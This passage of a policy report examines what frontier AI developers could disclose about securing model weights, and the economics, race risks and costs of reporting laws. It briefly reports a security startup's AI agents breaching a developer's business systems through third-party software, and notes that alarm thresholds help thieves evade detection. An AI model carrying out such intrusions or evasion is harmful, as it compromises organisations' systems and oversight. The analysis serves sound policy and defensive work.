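Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. A developer cannot reach a higher level by making up for weakness in one area, such as careless hiring, with strength in another, such as excellent software, because an attacker needs only one open route.

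RAND describes its lists of measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A claim to have reached SL4 therefore has a less definite meaning than a claim to have reached SL2, because it depends a good deal on whose judgement the developer relied on.

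According to RAND, nobody could reach SL5 in 2024, and doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Specialists are still working out what SL5 involves. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, first published as a revision in 2026, sets out requirements for AI data centres.

It is hard to say where the leading developers stand today. RAND did not grade individual companies, though many of its experts understood that organisations had already adopted many of the measures, especially the basic ones. SB 53 does not require developers to state their level on this or any other scale. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its new security controls were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. That is closest to SL3, but Anthropic uses its own scale and has trained much stronger models since. Such statements give officials little basis for comparing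 two developers' security.

Security levels are defined by the attackers a developer can stop, so a developer's level can fall even if its defences stay the same. The SL4 measures assume that state agencies hold large stocks of software flaws that nobody else knows about. If an AI system can find such flaws for $50, criminal groups may acquire them as well, and defences that stopped those groups in 2024 may no longer do so. Defenders can use the same systems to find and patch flaws first, so the net effect is uncertain. Even so, a developer that states its level needs to date it and support it with a recent test.

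### What officials and outsiders could do with the information

In the 2024 Federal Register notice, the Commerce Department said it expected military suppliers to build dual-use models into equipment such as aircraft, intelligence sensors and cybersecurity software. A hostile actor might disable or manipulate those models, so the government wanted security information to determine which models were secure enough for products essential to national defence. It also wanted to judge whether it should act to make the industry's products more secure, and whether developers had adequate safeguards against theft by foreign adversaries.

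These aims involve security against both tampering and theft. A military buyer worries mainly about tampering, because a model that an enemy has altered may fail in combat. The wider public has more to fear from theft, in which someone copies the model and the original still works. The two are connected, since someone who holds a copy can search it without time pressure for inputs that make the original fail. But a developer could guard well against one and badly against the other, so a military buyer needs a report that covers both.

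The government could get much of this information without a reporting law by demanding a security assessment before it signs a contract with a developer. But that would reach only the companies that want the government's business, and a developer with no defence work may still hold weights that a foreign state would like to steal. If officials knew which companies were weakly defended, they could warn those companies of specific threats or lend them expertise, which RAND expects the highest security level to require. The 2024 proposal did not commit the government to offering such help, so this benefit depended on officials choosing to act.

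Disclosure might also expose underinvestment. Suppose, for illustration, that a theft would cost a developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion, and that an extra security measure costs $30 million a year and cuts the annual chance of theft by one percentage point. The measure saves the developer only $10 million a year on average, so the developer declines to buy it, even though it would save $100 million a year once everyone's losses are counted. Any developer that bears only part of the loss has the same incentive to underinvest. RAND similarly warns against leaving security entirely to a company's internal process when the company's responsibility extends beyond its own finances, and says that rapid progress in AI would require far more spending on security than the industry appears to be heading toward.

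Developers have strong reasons to protect weights, which are among their most valuable assets, but their interests don't always match the public's. A rival company that stole a model would take the developer's customers but might do the public little harm, whereas a terrorist group could do great harm without taking any customers. Developers are therefore most likely to underspend on stopping the thieves most dangerous to the public, although a catastrophe traced to a developer's model would hurt the developer too.

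Once a developer's security measures are public, a defence buyer can refuse it a contract, an insurer can raise its premium, and legislators can require a minimum level of security if they see that voluntary spending falls short.

Disclosure can also make a developer accountable for its security claims, provided they are specific enough to be disproved. A promise of "industry-leading security" is so vague that it could hardly be disproved. A claim to stop criminal syndicates is more specific, but hard to test before a syndicate tries to steal the weights. A statement that nobody can copy the weights without two people's approval is much easier to enforce, because an inspector could check it in a day. But the statements that are easiest to enforce tend to describe actual defences, and for these the objection that disclosure helps attackers becomes serious.

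### When secrecy protects a system

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on computer security at the White House, tried to reconcile two old maxims. Software engineers hold that there is "no security through obscurity", because publishing a design lets others find its faults. Soldiers hold that "loose lips sink ships". Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, argues that either can be right, depending on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. That gives four cases:

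- Open-source software: publication helps defenders a great deal and attackers little, so publish.
- Military secrets: publication helps attackers a great deal and defenders little, so keep quiet.
- Information sharing: publication would help both, so the choice is difficult and it matters who receives the information.
- Public domain: publication helps neither very much, because the information is already available.

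How well secrecy protects a system depends heavily on how often attackers can try. Swire's earlier paper, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, gives the example of a military base defended by booby traps, which nobody expects the base to reveal. A hidden trap works well against the first intruder but badly if intruders can easily return, learn where the traps are and tell each other. Attackers can do this to firewalls, mass-market software and encryption methods, so secrecy protects these much less than it protects the base. Some things should stay secret regardless. In *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, Swire (2004) agreed with members of a security mailing list that nobody should disclose passwords.

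A frontier developer has defences of both sorts. Attackers constantly probe its email, login pages and purchased software, and the same products protect thousands of other companies, so a statement that staff use multifactor login tells an attacker almost nothing. But the developer may have built the controls immediately around the weights specially, few attackers ever reach them, and a failed attempt can set off an alarm that ends the attacker's whole operation. Swire's reasoning supports keeping the details of these controls secret. So do RAND's SL4 measures, which include treating sensitive details of the weight security system as protected information.

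Publicity would also do little to help other defenders here. Swire finds that publicity helps defenders most when a system has many outside users, when nobody can warn only the friendly ones, and when no central authority can make them apply a fix. Frontier developers are in nearly the opposite position, and they are so few that an official who learned of a flaw in one company's defences could warn the others privately.

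Barry Fitzgerald, who replied to Swire on the mailing list, thought that the two maxims conflict less than Swire supposed. He wrote that open-source advocates want disclosure of programs that people receive but do not object to an owner keeping private customisations secret. His criticism strengthens the argument for secrecy about weight storage, because outsiders do not install a developer's storage system or need its design to protect their own computers.

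There is some evidence that attackers read what defenders publish. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on software flaws that became public through full disclosure with attacks on flaws that went through a limited-disclosure process. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack after someone reported the flaw. This is a good reason not to publish known flaws in a developer's defences, but a much weaker reason to withhold the developer's security level, which gives an attacker nothing to exploit directly.

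### One defence described three ways

A developer might keep two terabytes of model weights on isolated machines behind a device that lets out no more than one megabyte a second, and require two people to approve any change to that limit. The limit would leave enough capacity for the text the model writes, but copying the weights would take about 23 days, long enough for the security team to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought this kind of defence extremely useful, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to ordinary use, so a regulator would have reason to ask how well it works.

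The developer could describe this defence in three degrees of detail.

| Form | What the developer might disclose | What defenders and the public gain | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level attained | The weights are secured to SL3, and an outside assessor confirmed this in June | Buyers, officials and investors can compare developers | An idea of which developer is easiest to rob |
| Types of control | The developer limits outgoing data, requires two approvals and commissions yearly outside tests | Specialists can look for gaps, and other developers can copy good ideas | Confirmation of measures they might have guessed, and hints from what is missing |
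| Configuration | The exact limit, the device and its software version, the approvers' names, and what sets off the alarm | An inspector can test whether the defence works | Help in avoiding detection |

Disclosing a security level is easy for a well-defended company but awkward for a poorly defended one. If only one developer reports SL2, criminals learn which developer to target. Pressure would also do the most good there, so exempting that developer would defeat the purpose of the rule. A regulator could receive the weak result in confidence and give the developer a few months to improve before publishing it.

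An attacker learns more from what a developer's list of control types omits than from what it includes, because RAND has already published such a list for every security level and a competent attacker will assume that a large developer has read it. If the list covers software in detail but doesn't mention staff, an attacker may conclude that it would be easier to get the weights through an employee. A standard list that all developers complete at the same level of detail would reduce this problem, provided they didn't have to mark each missing item publicly.

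Details of how the security measures are configured, such as software version numbers, have almost no value to voters, investors or the rest of the public. But a thief who knows the threshold that triggers an alarm can try to stay below it. An inspector needs these details to check whether the two-approval rule works, but can see them in private.

The best arrangement is probably for developers to publish their security level and the broad types of control they use, and to share the configuration of those controls only with the people who test them. Outsiders can't check the stated level without details that would also help a thief. An independent assessor might solve this by reviewing the details in confidence and publishing a conclusion, if readers have reason to trust the assessor.

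### Redactions and government files

Developers in California largely decide for themselves how much detail to publish, because the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lets them redact what is "necessary" to protect interests such as their cybersecurity and trade secrets. In the example above, a developer could redact the configuration and the document would still serve its purpose. If the developer also redacted the level and the control types, readers would learn only that it had a security programme.

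The developer does not have to file the full version, so no official routinely checks whether a redaction was necessary. But the developer must keep the original, which makes a later investigation possible and somewhat deters unnecessary redactions.

A company may also have mixed motives for secrecy. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, a later work by Swire, distinguishes between keeping attackers out and keeping information from rivals. California law allows redaction on both grounds, but they call for different tests. A security redaction makes sense if the passage would help an attacker who already knows the standard defences, and a trade-secret redaction makes sense if a competitor would benefit from reading it. If a sentence fails both tests, such as one admitting that the last outside review took place three years ago, the company may be redacting it only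 to avoid embarrassment.

Sending the full versions to a government agency, as the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would require, creates another place they could be stolen from. A spy who breaks into the agency might learn about every company's defences instead of just one's. Commerce acknowledged in the Federal Register notice that the information it planned to collect would be "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it. The Defense Production Act restrains officials from publishing the reports, but it doesn't stop foreign intelligence services from stealing them. RAND names multiple US intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches.

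SB 53 provides some protection for the information the state holds. California's Office of Emergency Services must restrict summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models to staff with a specific need to know, and must guard them against unauthorised access. Officials must "strongly consider" the developer's cybersecurity before passing an incident report to other parts of government, and the yearly public summary must leave out anything that would compromise that cybersecurity. The law sets no technical standard for the office's own computers.

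Collecting fewer details about developers' security would be safer than trying to protect those details better. An inspector could examine the configuration at the developer's premises and file only the security level it meets, so a thief who broke into the agency would not find out how the weights are protected. The drawback is that officials could not return to the details later, for instance to find out which companies use a device that has turned out to be faulty. They would have to ask each company again, which is tolerable when there are so few.

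### Claims that nobody has checked

An unverified security claim can do harm even if nobody steals the weights. An official who believes that a developer has reached SL3 may send scarce help elsewhere, and a military buyer may stop asking questions. If the developer is only at SL2, both would have made better decisions without the claim. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that five leading companies had published or updated fuller safety frameworks, but that the frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

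SB 53's ban on materially false statements helps more against lies than against honest mistakes, because it exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, and overconfidence about security is often sincere. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. A company could therefore truthfully report that it knew of no breach while an intruder was reading its files.

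Hiring a team to attempt a break-in gives better evidence of security than a record with no known breaches, because it does not rely on the developer to notice a real attacker. RAND includes mandatory outside reviews from security level 2 (SL2) upwards, and at SL3 it specifies an elite external team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. A developer could publish who last tested its defences, when, and how much access the testers had. Readers would learn more from this than from a long description of policies, and it would not reveal how the defences work. If the testers reached the weights, the developer could tell the government at once and the public after fixing the fault.

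### Models whose weights anyone can download

There is little reason to report how weights are secured once a developer has published them. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that anyone can download. California's framework duty accordingly covers only "unreleased" weights. The law doesn't define the word, but it most naturally includes weights that stay on the developer's servers while the public uses the model through a website.

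Developers of open models still need to secure the weights before publishing them. Testing may reveal that a model could help someone build a weapon, and the developer can keep it from the public only if nobody has already stolen the weights. After publication, users need to know that nobody has altered the model they download. For open models, publishing a digital fingerprint that lets users check their copy would be more useful than describing the physical security of servers.

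The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* raised a related objection in 2024. The Center, a think tank that generally favours light regulation of data and technology, supported collecting information about the AI industry but argued that questions about the "ownership and possession" of weights suit open-source projects badly. Contributors may work informally and in several countries, with no clear owner, and the paperwork could put them off. The criticism of the question is fair, since everyone who has downloaded a published model possesses it. The concern about paperwork is less persuasive, because a training run above 10^26 operations needs an enormous amount of hardware, and whoever owns or rents that hardware can usually handle the paperwork. The rule could have met the objection by asking about security only up to the date of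 publication.

### Two incidents in October 2026

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device hidden in one of its conference rooms. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers on 9 October, and prosecutors charged the engineer with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. The complaint does not explain what the engineer might have wanted to do with the recordings, according to *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. OpenAI dismissed the engineer, but said it had no indication that they had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. In November, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

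A microphone can pick up research methods, though it cannot copy terabytes of weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some of these methods can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Such knowledge is spread across documents, code and people's heads, so a developer cannot secure it in one place as it can a file of weights. SB 53's cybersecurity clause covers only weights, so a developer could describe its protection of them fully and accurately without mentioning the risk revealed by this case.

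Later that month, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems. The agents got in through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). They reached sales, personnel and IT systems (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion. According to AiSeek's short news summary, *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), the company said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it had closed the access the same day, and that no one had reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

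The intrusion shows that a leading developer's outer defences can fail quickly, and that they depend partly on other companies' software. It is weak evidence about the security of the weights, which a careful developer keeps behind separate controls. However, an AI agent that does a skilled intruder's work in half a day makes attacks easier to repeat. By Swire's reasoning, easy repetition makes secrecy less valuable, at least for the outer defences.

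In both cases, the company itself gave the assurance that the weights were safe. As the companies describe them, neither event would have triggered an incident report under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, because nobody reached the weights. The public learned of them through a criminal case and a startup's announcement. If companies had to report near misses in confidence, such events would be covered, and officials might learn of a weakness before a thief used it. Legislators would have to define a near miss narrowly, because large companies repel minor attacks every day and an agency would learn very little from a report of each one.

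## What economic models predict about disclosure

Whether developers need a legal duty to report depends partly on what they would reveal without one. Economists have studied this since the 1980s, using models in which a seller knows the quality of its product and buyers don't. Their best-known result is that sellers reveal everything voluntarily if proof costs nothing and lying is impossible. Those conditions fit frontier AI poorly, which strengthens the case for a mandate. But models of technology races suggest that publishing some kinds of information could make a disaster more likely.

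### How silence gives a company away

Suppose three developers sell similar models with safety ratings of 9, 5 and 1, and buyers pay $1 per point. Buyers know the three ratings but not which developer has which. A developer can prove its rating or say nothing, but it can't lie.

Suppose three developers sell models worth 9, 5 and 1 to buyers, who can't tell which is which. If all three developers stay silent, buyers pay each of them the average, 5. The best developer can earn more by proving that its model is worth 9. The remaining two models are then worth 3 on average, so the middle developer proves that its model is worth 5. Buyers now know that the last model is worth 1, whether or not its developer discloses anything. Economists call this process unravelling.

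*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) showed that buyers can infer quality from what a seller discloses, even with a single seller who will never meet the buyer again and so has the most to gain by misleading. Suppose a box can hold up to 100 apples and its label promises "at least six". A sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. By the same logic, the buyer concludes that a box with no label is empty.

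In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached a similar result for what he called a persuasion game, in which a salesman or a regulated company chooses which facts to show a customer or a regulator. If showing facts costs nothing and the audience can tell when something is missing, the audience should adopt "extreme skepticism" and assume that any missing fact is very unfavourable. The salesman or company then does best by showing everything.

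Grossman concluded that a disclosure law has no role where disclosure is free, and may do harm. For example, American securities law requires companies that issue shares to disclose every material fact. Sellers who fear lawsuits respond with so much detail that buyers struggle to find what matters. Grossman warned readers to treat his conclusion with "extreme caution" where disclosure is costly.

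### What changes when disclosure is costly

Suppose it costs 2.5 to prove a rating. The best developer still speaks, because its price rises by 4, from 5 to 9. The middle developer would gain only 2, from 3 to 5, so it stays silent and sells at the same price as the worst. The outcome depends on the cost:

| Cost of proving a rating | Who proves it | Price of each silent company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The 9 and the 5, which exposes the 1 | 1 |
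| 1.5 | The 9 and the 5, which exposes the 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | Only the 9 | 3 |
| 4.5 | Nobody | 5 |

The accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia introduced a disclosure cost into economic models in 1983. Economists usually interpret it as a proprietary cost, the loss a company suffers because competitors learn from what it discloses. A shorter form can reduce the cost of staff hours, but it can't do much about proprietary cost, which tends to be highest for the most informative disclosures.

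Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, give examples of how disclosure could help an AI developer's rivals. If a developer reveals how it divides its computing power between internal and public models, rivals may work out its research strategy. If it reveals which family an internal model belongs to, they may learn of a new training run long before the product is released. Developers act on such worries. For example, when the evaluator METR assessed the pace of Anthropic's research in November 2026, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers.

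Part of a developer's proprietary cost is a gain to someone else. If a rival saves $20 million by copying a disclosed method, the developer's loss of customers overstates the cost to society. The exceptions are when developers invest less in research because they expect rivals to copy the results, or when the disclosure helps someone dangerous.

In the three-company example, if proving a rating costs 2.5, a law that requires every company to do so costs the two silent companies 5 in total. Buyers still pay those two companies a total of 6, but one now receives 5 and the other 1, instead of 3 each. If nothing else changes, the companies have spent 5 to move 2 from one to the other. The law is worth having only if somebody uses the new information, for instance if the worst developer improves or an official intervenes.

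Voluntary disclosure can be wasteful for the same reason. The best developer pays 2.5 to raise its own price at the others' expense, whether or not anyone is safer. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2009) asks whether sellers who bear the cost of testing and reporting will do too little or too much. For frontier AI, too little testing and reporting seems more likely, because so much of the benefit goes to people who aren't customers.

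Confidential reporting lowers the cost of disclosure and keeps some of the benefit. If 2 of the 2.5 in disclosure costs comes from revealing proprietary information, reporting only to a regulator costs the developer 0.5 plus the expected cost of a leak. Buyers learn nothing from the report, so the benefit depends entirely on what the regulator does with it.

### Where frontier AI breaks the assumptions

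Unravelling depends on buyers paying less for a product they suspect is bad. AI buyers have little reason to do so when the risk falls mostly on others. If buyers care only a tenth as much about the ratings as the public does, the best developer's reward for proving its rating of 9 falls from 4 to 0.4. A disclosure cost of 0.5 would then keep all three companies from disclosing. This is probably the strongest economic argument for a mandate, because better-informed customers would not solve the problem.

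Grossman's argument also applies only to claims that someone can easily check afterwards. Anyone can count apples, but a patient can't verify a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". A developer's claim that its model is very unlikely to escape human control is similarly hard to verify. If nobody can check the ratings, the worst developer will claim a 9 as well and buyers will ignore everyone's claims. A mandate without verification doesn't fix this, because all three developers will still report a 9.

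The audience must also be able to tell that something is missing. In one version of Milgrom's 1981 model, the salesman reports the most favourable facts and withholds the rest. A developer that ran ten dangerous-capability tests could similarly publish the best three results, and a reader who didn't know about the other seven tests would have no reason to suspect an omission. A standard list of tests would help because readers could see which results were missing.

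A company may also stay silent because it has no information to disclose. In a 1985 model by another accounting theorist, Ronald Dye, outsiders can't tell such companies from those that are concealing something. Suppose that ratings of 1, 5 and 9 are equally likely and that half of all developers have never tested their models. A developer that has tested and found a 5 or a 9 will prove it. One that has found a 1 will keep quiet, and buyers will value its model at 4, because most silent developers haven't tested. If developers had to test as well as report, those with a 1 could no longer pass as untested.

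Grossman himself identified another case for mandates, when a product can go wrong in so many ways that a buyer may not know what to ask. A house buyer can't list every possible defect, so a law requiring the seller to reveal known ones saves both sides a great deal of trouble. Officials who regulate a new kind of AI model are in a similar position. A duty to disclose any serious hazard the developer has found would work better for them than a fixed questionnaire, although it could also lead to the defensive over-reporting that Grossman feared.

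### When information makes a race more dangerous

In the models described so far, more information does no harm beyond its cost. It can do harm when companies or countries are racing and can speed up by neglecting safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The teams also have a level of enmity, which ranges from zero, where a team doesn't mind who builds a successful AI, to one, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

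For two teams with a maximum capability of 2 and enmity of 1, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these results:

| What teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% |

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3, and both know this. The weaker team could reach a score of 1.3 by abandoning safety altogether, so the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without falling behind, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%. If the weaker team's capability is instead 0.2 and both teams know this, the leader can be completely safe and still win, whereas under secrecy it would still take a 25% risk. Public information therefore lowers the risk when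 the gap in capability is wide but raises it when the gap is narrow, and for these settings the harm is larger on average.

The result depends on the settings. With enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.5, the same formulas give a risk of 78% under secrecy and 67% when capabilities are public. Total ignorance is still safest, but it isn't a practical option. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI teams were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers can now compare their models on shared tests, so the useful comparison is between secrecy and public knowledge.

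*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to develop a dangerous military technology. It relaxes the assumption that the highest score always wins by adding some luck to the outcome. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a lead raises a state's chance of winning. At a decisiveness of 1, a state that leads by 0.1 has a 52% chance of winning; at 6, it has a 65% chance.

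When luck affects who wins, public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that even a small lead nearly guarantees victory. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, private information becomes safer above a decisiveness of 6. When a small lead guarantees little, neither state gains much by cutting corners to get it, and a state that can see it is far behind has less reason to gamble. Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, whatever the states know.

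The Cold War illustrates both effects. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American officials believed they were far behind and built missiles rapidly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and discovered that the Soviet Union had four, so credible information might have prevented much of the build-up. By contrast, the launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 revealed a real Soviet capability and started a race between two close rivals. Neither case tests the mechanism, since many other things influenced both races.

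It is unclear how decisive the race between AI developers is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology builds on an existing one and researchers know what produces progress, and low when success depends on finding a new idea. AI development involves both kinds of progress. Enmity is also hard to judge, but for most companies it is presumably below 1, because they would rather lose customers to a rival than have a catastrophe.

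Both models assume that a disaster hurts every competitor fully, but a company's shareholders can lose no more than their investment. In the basic versions, only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues make the risk depend on the loser's safety too, both sides spend less on safety and the risk rises. This version is closer to the situation of AI developers, because several of them run powerful models at the same time.

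A result of 42% is therefore not a forecast. Nobody has measured the enmity between two AI companies or knows how much capability a company gains by skipping a safety test. Models like these can show the direction of an effect and what would reverse it, but not whether publishing a particular test result would raise the risk of disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, by ten points, or by no noticeable amount.

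### Capabilities and safeguards

The information that raises risk in the race models is about capability. Neither model lets a team reveal its safety level before the race is over, so neither is evidence against publishing safety measures. Publishing them might well help. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to take fewer risks than competition would push them into, and note that secrecy makes the necessary trust harder to build. A developer that can confirm its rivals are testing properly has less reason to fear that its own caution will make it lose the lead. But a rival might see proof of slow, careful testing as a chance to overtake.

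Charnock and colleagues also consider the two kinds of disclosure separately, for models that developers use internally. They warn that if a company publicly reports a large shift of computing power to internal research, competitors may feel compelled to speed up their own. To reduce this risk, they suggest publishing only summaries, delaying publication, or giving the details in confidence to regulators and trusted outsiders. They expect public examples of good safeguard practices to pressure other developers to match them.

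Existing law partly follows this division. California keeps reports on the risks of internal use confidential, and its public reports on new models appear at release, when rivals can test the models anyway. The 2023 federal scheme covered training runs planned for the next six months, which a competitor in a close race would want to know about, but it kept the reports inside government.

A developer can never completely separate information about its safeguards from information about its model's capabilities. If it announces that it has switched on safeguards meant for models that could help build a biological weapon, it also reveals that its model may have that ability. The announcement is probably still worth making, because it gives rivals little technical help and gives everyone else a reason to check the safeguards.

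### Letting developers choose between audit and liability

A uniform reporting duty treats careful and careless companies alike. The Harvard economist Roland Fryer proposed an alternative in the *Wall Street Journal* in March 2026. Fryer's *The Economics of Regulating AI* starts from the problem that a regulator can't observe a company's true costs, motives or daily behaviour, and that the company takes advantage of this. He would offer developers a menu of options. A developer could open itself fully to a certified auditor in return for lighter rules, or it could keep its secrets and accept strict liability, which means paying for any harm it causes even if it was not careless.

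In what economists call screening, a well-designed menu of options leads companies to reveal whether they are safe or risky by what they choose. Suppose an accident would cause $10 billion of harm, and the annual chance of causing one is 0.2% for a safe developer and 2% for a risky one. Openness costs either developer $10 million, and an auditor catches a risky developer 60% of the time and fines it $500 million.

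| Developer | Expected yearly cost of audit | Expected yearly cost of liability |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | $10 million | $20 million |
| Risky | $310 million | $200 million |

The safe developer chooses the audit and the risky one chooses liability, so the regulator can tell them apart by their choices. This works only if disclosure costs a safe developer less than its expected liability, and the expected fine makes the audit cost a risky developer more than liability would.

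This separation can easily fail, because risky developers may choose the audit or safe developers may choose liability. If the auditor catches only 30% of risky developers, the audit costs them $160 million on average, so they choose it and usually pass as safe. If the auditor also wrongly fines 3% of safe developers, the audit costs a safe developer $25 million and it prefers liability. A proprietary cost of $30 million would have the same effect. The safest developer may be the hardest to attract to the audit, because it expects to pay so little in damages.

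Limited wealth is a more basic problem. If a developer can pay only $2 billion before going bankrupt, the expected cost of liability falls to $4 million for the safe company and $40 million for the risky one. Both then choose liability, the regulator learns nothing, and victims of a $10 billion accident go mostly uncompensated. The menu therefore works worst for the catastrophic risks that reporting laws mainly address. It also depends on developers knowing how risky they are, which is doubtful for a company with a new kind of model.

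Compulsory insurance could cover the missing $8 billion if insurers were willing to sell it. Grossman saw warranties as a substitute for claims that buyers can't check, and noted that insurance reveals quality only if its terms differ between sellers. An insurer would have to inspect both the safe and the risky developer to set different premiums for them, so even a developer that chose liability to keep its secrets would have to reveal them to the insurer.

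## Estimates of what reporting costs developers

Published estimates of what reporting costs a frontier developer were calculated in advance, not taken from records of company spending. They still roughly agree on the size of the cost. A company that can afford to train a frontier model would probably spend well under 1% of its revenue on writing the reports. Most of the uncertainty comes from costs that the estimates omit or barely cover: legal risk, delay, and testing or security work that the company would not otherwise have done.

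### Where the costs arise

The most visible cost is the time it takes to write a report. Lawyers and compliance staff do much of this work, but they need answers from the researchers who ran the tests. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* classes paperwork as an administrative cost, rather than a substantive cost such as re-engineering a product to meet a standard. SB 53 adds some administrative work beyond the reports. For example, a large frontier developer must run a channel through which safety staff can raise concerns anonymously, and must give monthly updates to each person who uses it.

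For a frontier developer, the substantive costs are mainly testing and security. SB 53 imposes few of these directly, because it requires developers to describe their tests and defences without setting a level they must reach. But some reporting duties depend on other work. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide to the amended RAISE Act, advises developers to set up systems that detect unauthorised access to weights and loss of control, and to make sure that staff can distinguish a technical bug from a critical safety incident in time for New York's 72-hour deadline. Reporting an incident therefore costs little if a company already monitors its models this way, but other companies have to pay for the monitoring first.

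Publishing a statement also creates legal risk, because a regulator may later argue that the statement was false or that the company failed to act on it. Even a careful company can fail to comply by mistake and be fined. If a developer has a 5% chance each year of a $1 million penalty, its expected cost is $50,000 a year, which is more than the lowest estimate below for writing the reports. It will also pay lawyers to reduce that chance.

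California's legislators substantially reduced the burden SB 53 would place on developers before they passed it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), amendments that addressed opponents' concerns lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, exempted reasonable statements made in good faith, dropped the independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and moved assessments of internal use from public documents to confidential summaries.

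A delayed launch could cost a developer more than all the other costs of reporting. Suppose a company has $500 million in annual revenue and expects a new model to raise it by 20%. Each week of delay would cost the company about $1.9 million in sales, although some customers would buy later. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its transparency report before or at the time of release but doesn't require it to wait for approval, so the requirement would delay a launch only if the report wasn't ready. New York's requirement is slightly closer to a permit, because a large developer must file its ownership statement before it develops or deploys a frontier model in the state.

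American environmental law shows how long the delays can be when an activity must wait for a document. Federal agencies must prepare an environmental impact statement before major actions that significantly affect the environment. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* cites a 2014 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, which put the cost of a statement at $250,000 to $2 million and the average time to complete one at 1,675 days, or more than four and a half years. An estimate that covered only the writing would leave out the effects of this delay.

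Competitors may also learn from what a developer discloses, a cost that no estimate of staff hours captures.

### Why only the incremental cost counts

The incremental cost of a reporting law is what a developer spends beyond what it would have spent without the law. If a developer already spends $5 million testing a model for dangerous capabilities and writing up the results, and a law requires it to add a page that takes ten hours, the law adds only the cost of those ten hours of work. If the developer would otherwise have done no testing, a law requiring the same tests and write-up would cost it millions of dollars.

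SB 53 adds little cost for companies that already publish system cards, the long documents that many developers release with new models. A developer can meet the transparency-report requirement by including the required information in its system card instead of writing a separate document. In a letter quoted by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), the bill's sponsors called its requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing."

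The bill's sponsors had an interest in making compliance sound inexpensive. Anthropic's support suggests that at least one developer expected to comply without much trouble, but it is weak evidence about other developers. A company that already meets a standard may gain when the law makes its rivals pay to meet it too. The Business Software Alliance, the Consumer Technology Association and several other industry groups opposed the bill.

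Two costs remain even for a company whose existing documents would already satisfy the law. First, the company loses some freedom to change its mind, because it must publish a justification for dropping a promise it could once have dropped quietly, and it can be fined for breaking one. Second, it may want to cut its testing in some future year, when money is short or a rival is ahead. If the law prevents the cut, the expense of that testing becomes an incremental cost of the law. Compliance that adds almost no expense today could therefore become expensive later, when the law would also be changing the company's behaviour most.

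### The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours

In its 2024 proposal, the Commerce Department estimated that its survey would take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents, and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. The Federal Register notice does not explain how officials arrived at 5,000 hours, divide the hours between tasks, or convert them into dollars. Under the proposal, companies that had answered the January 2024 survey would have reported only additions and changes, and those with nothing new could have sent a short notice saying so.

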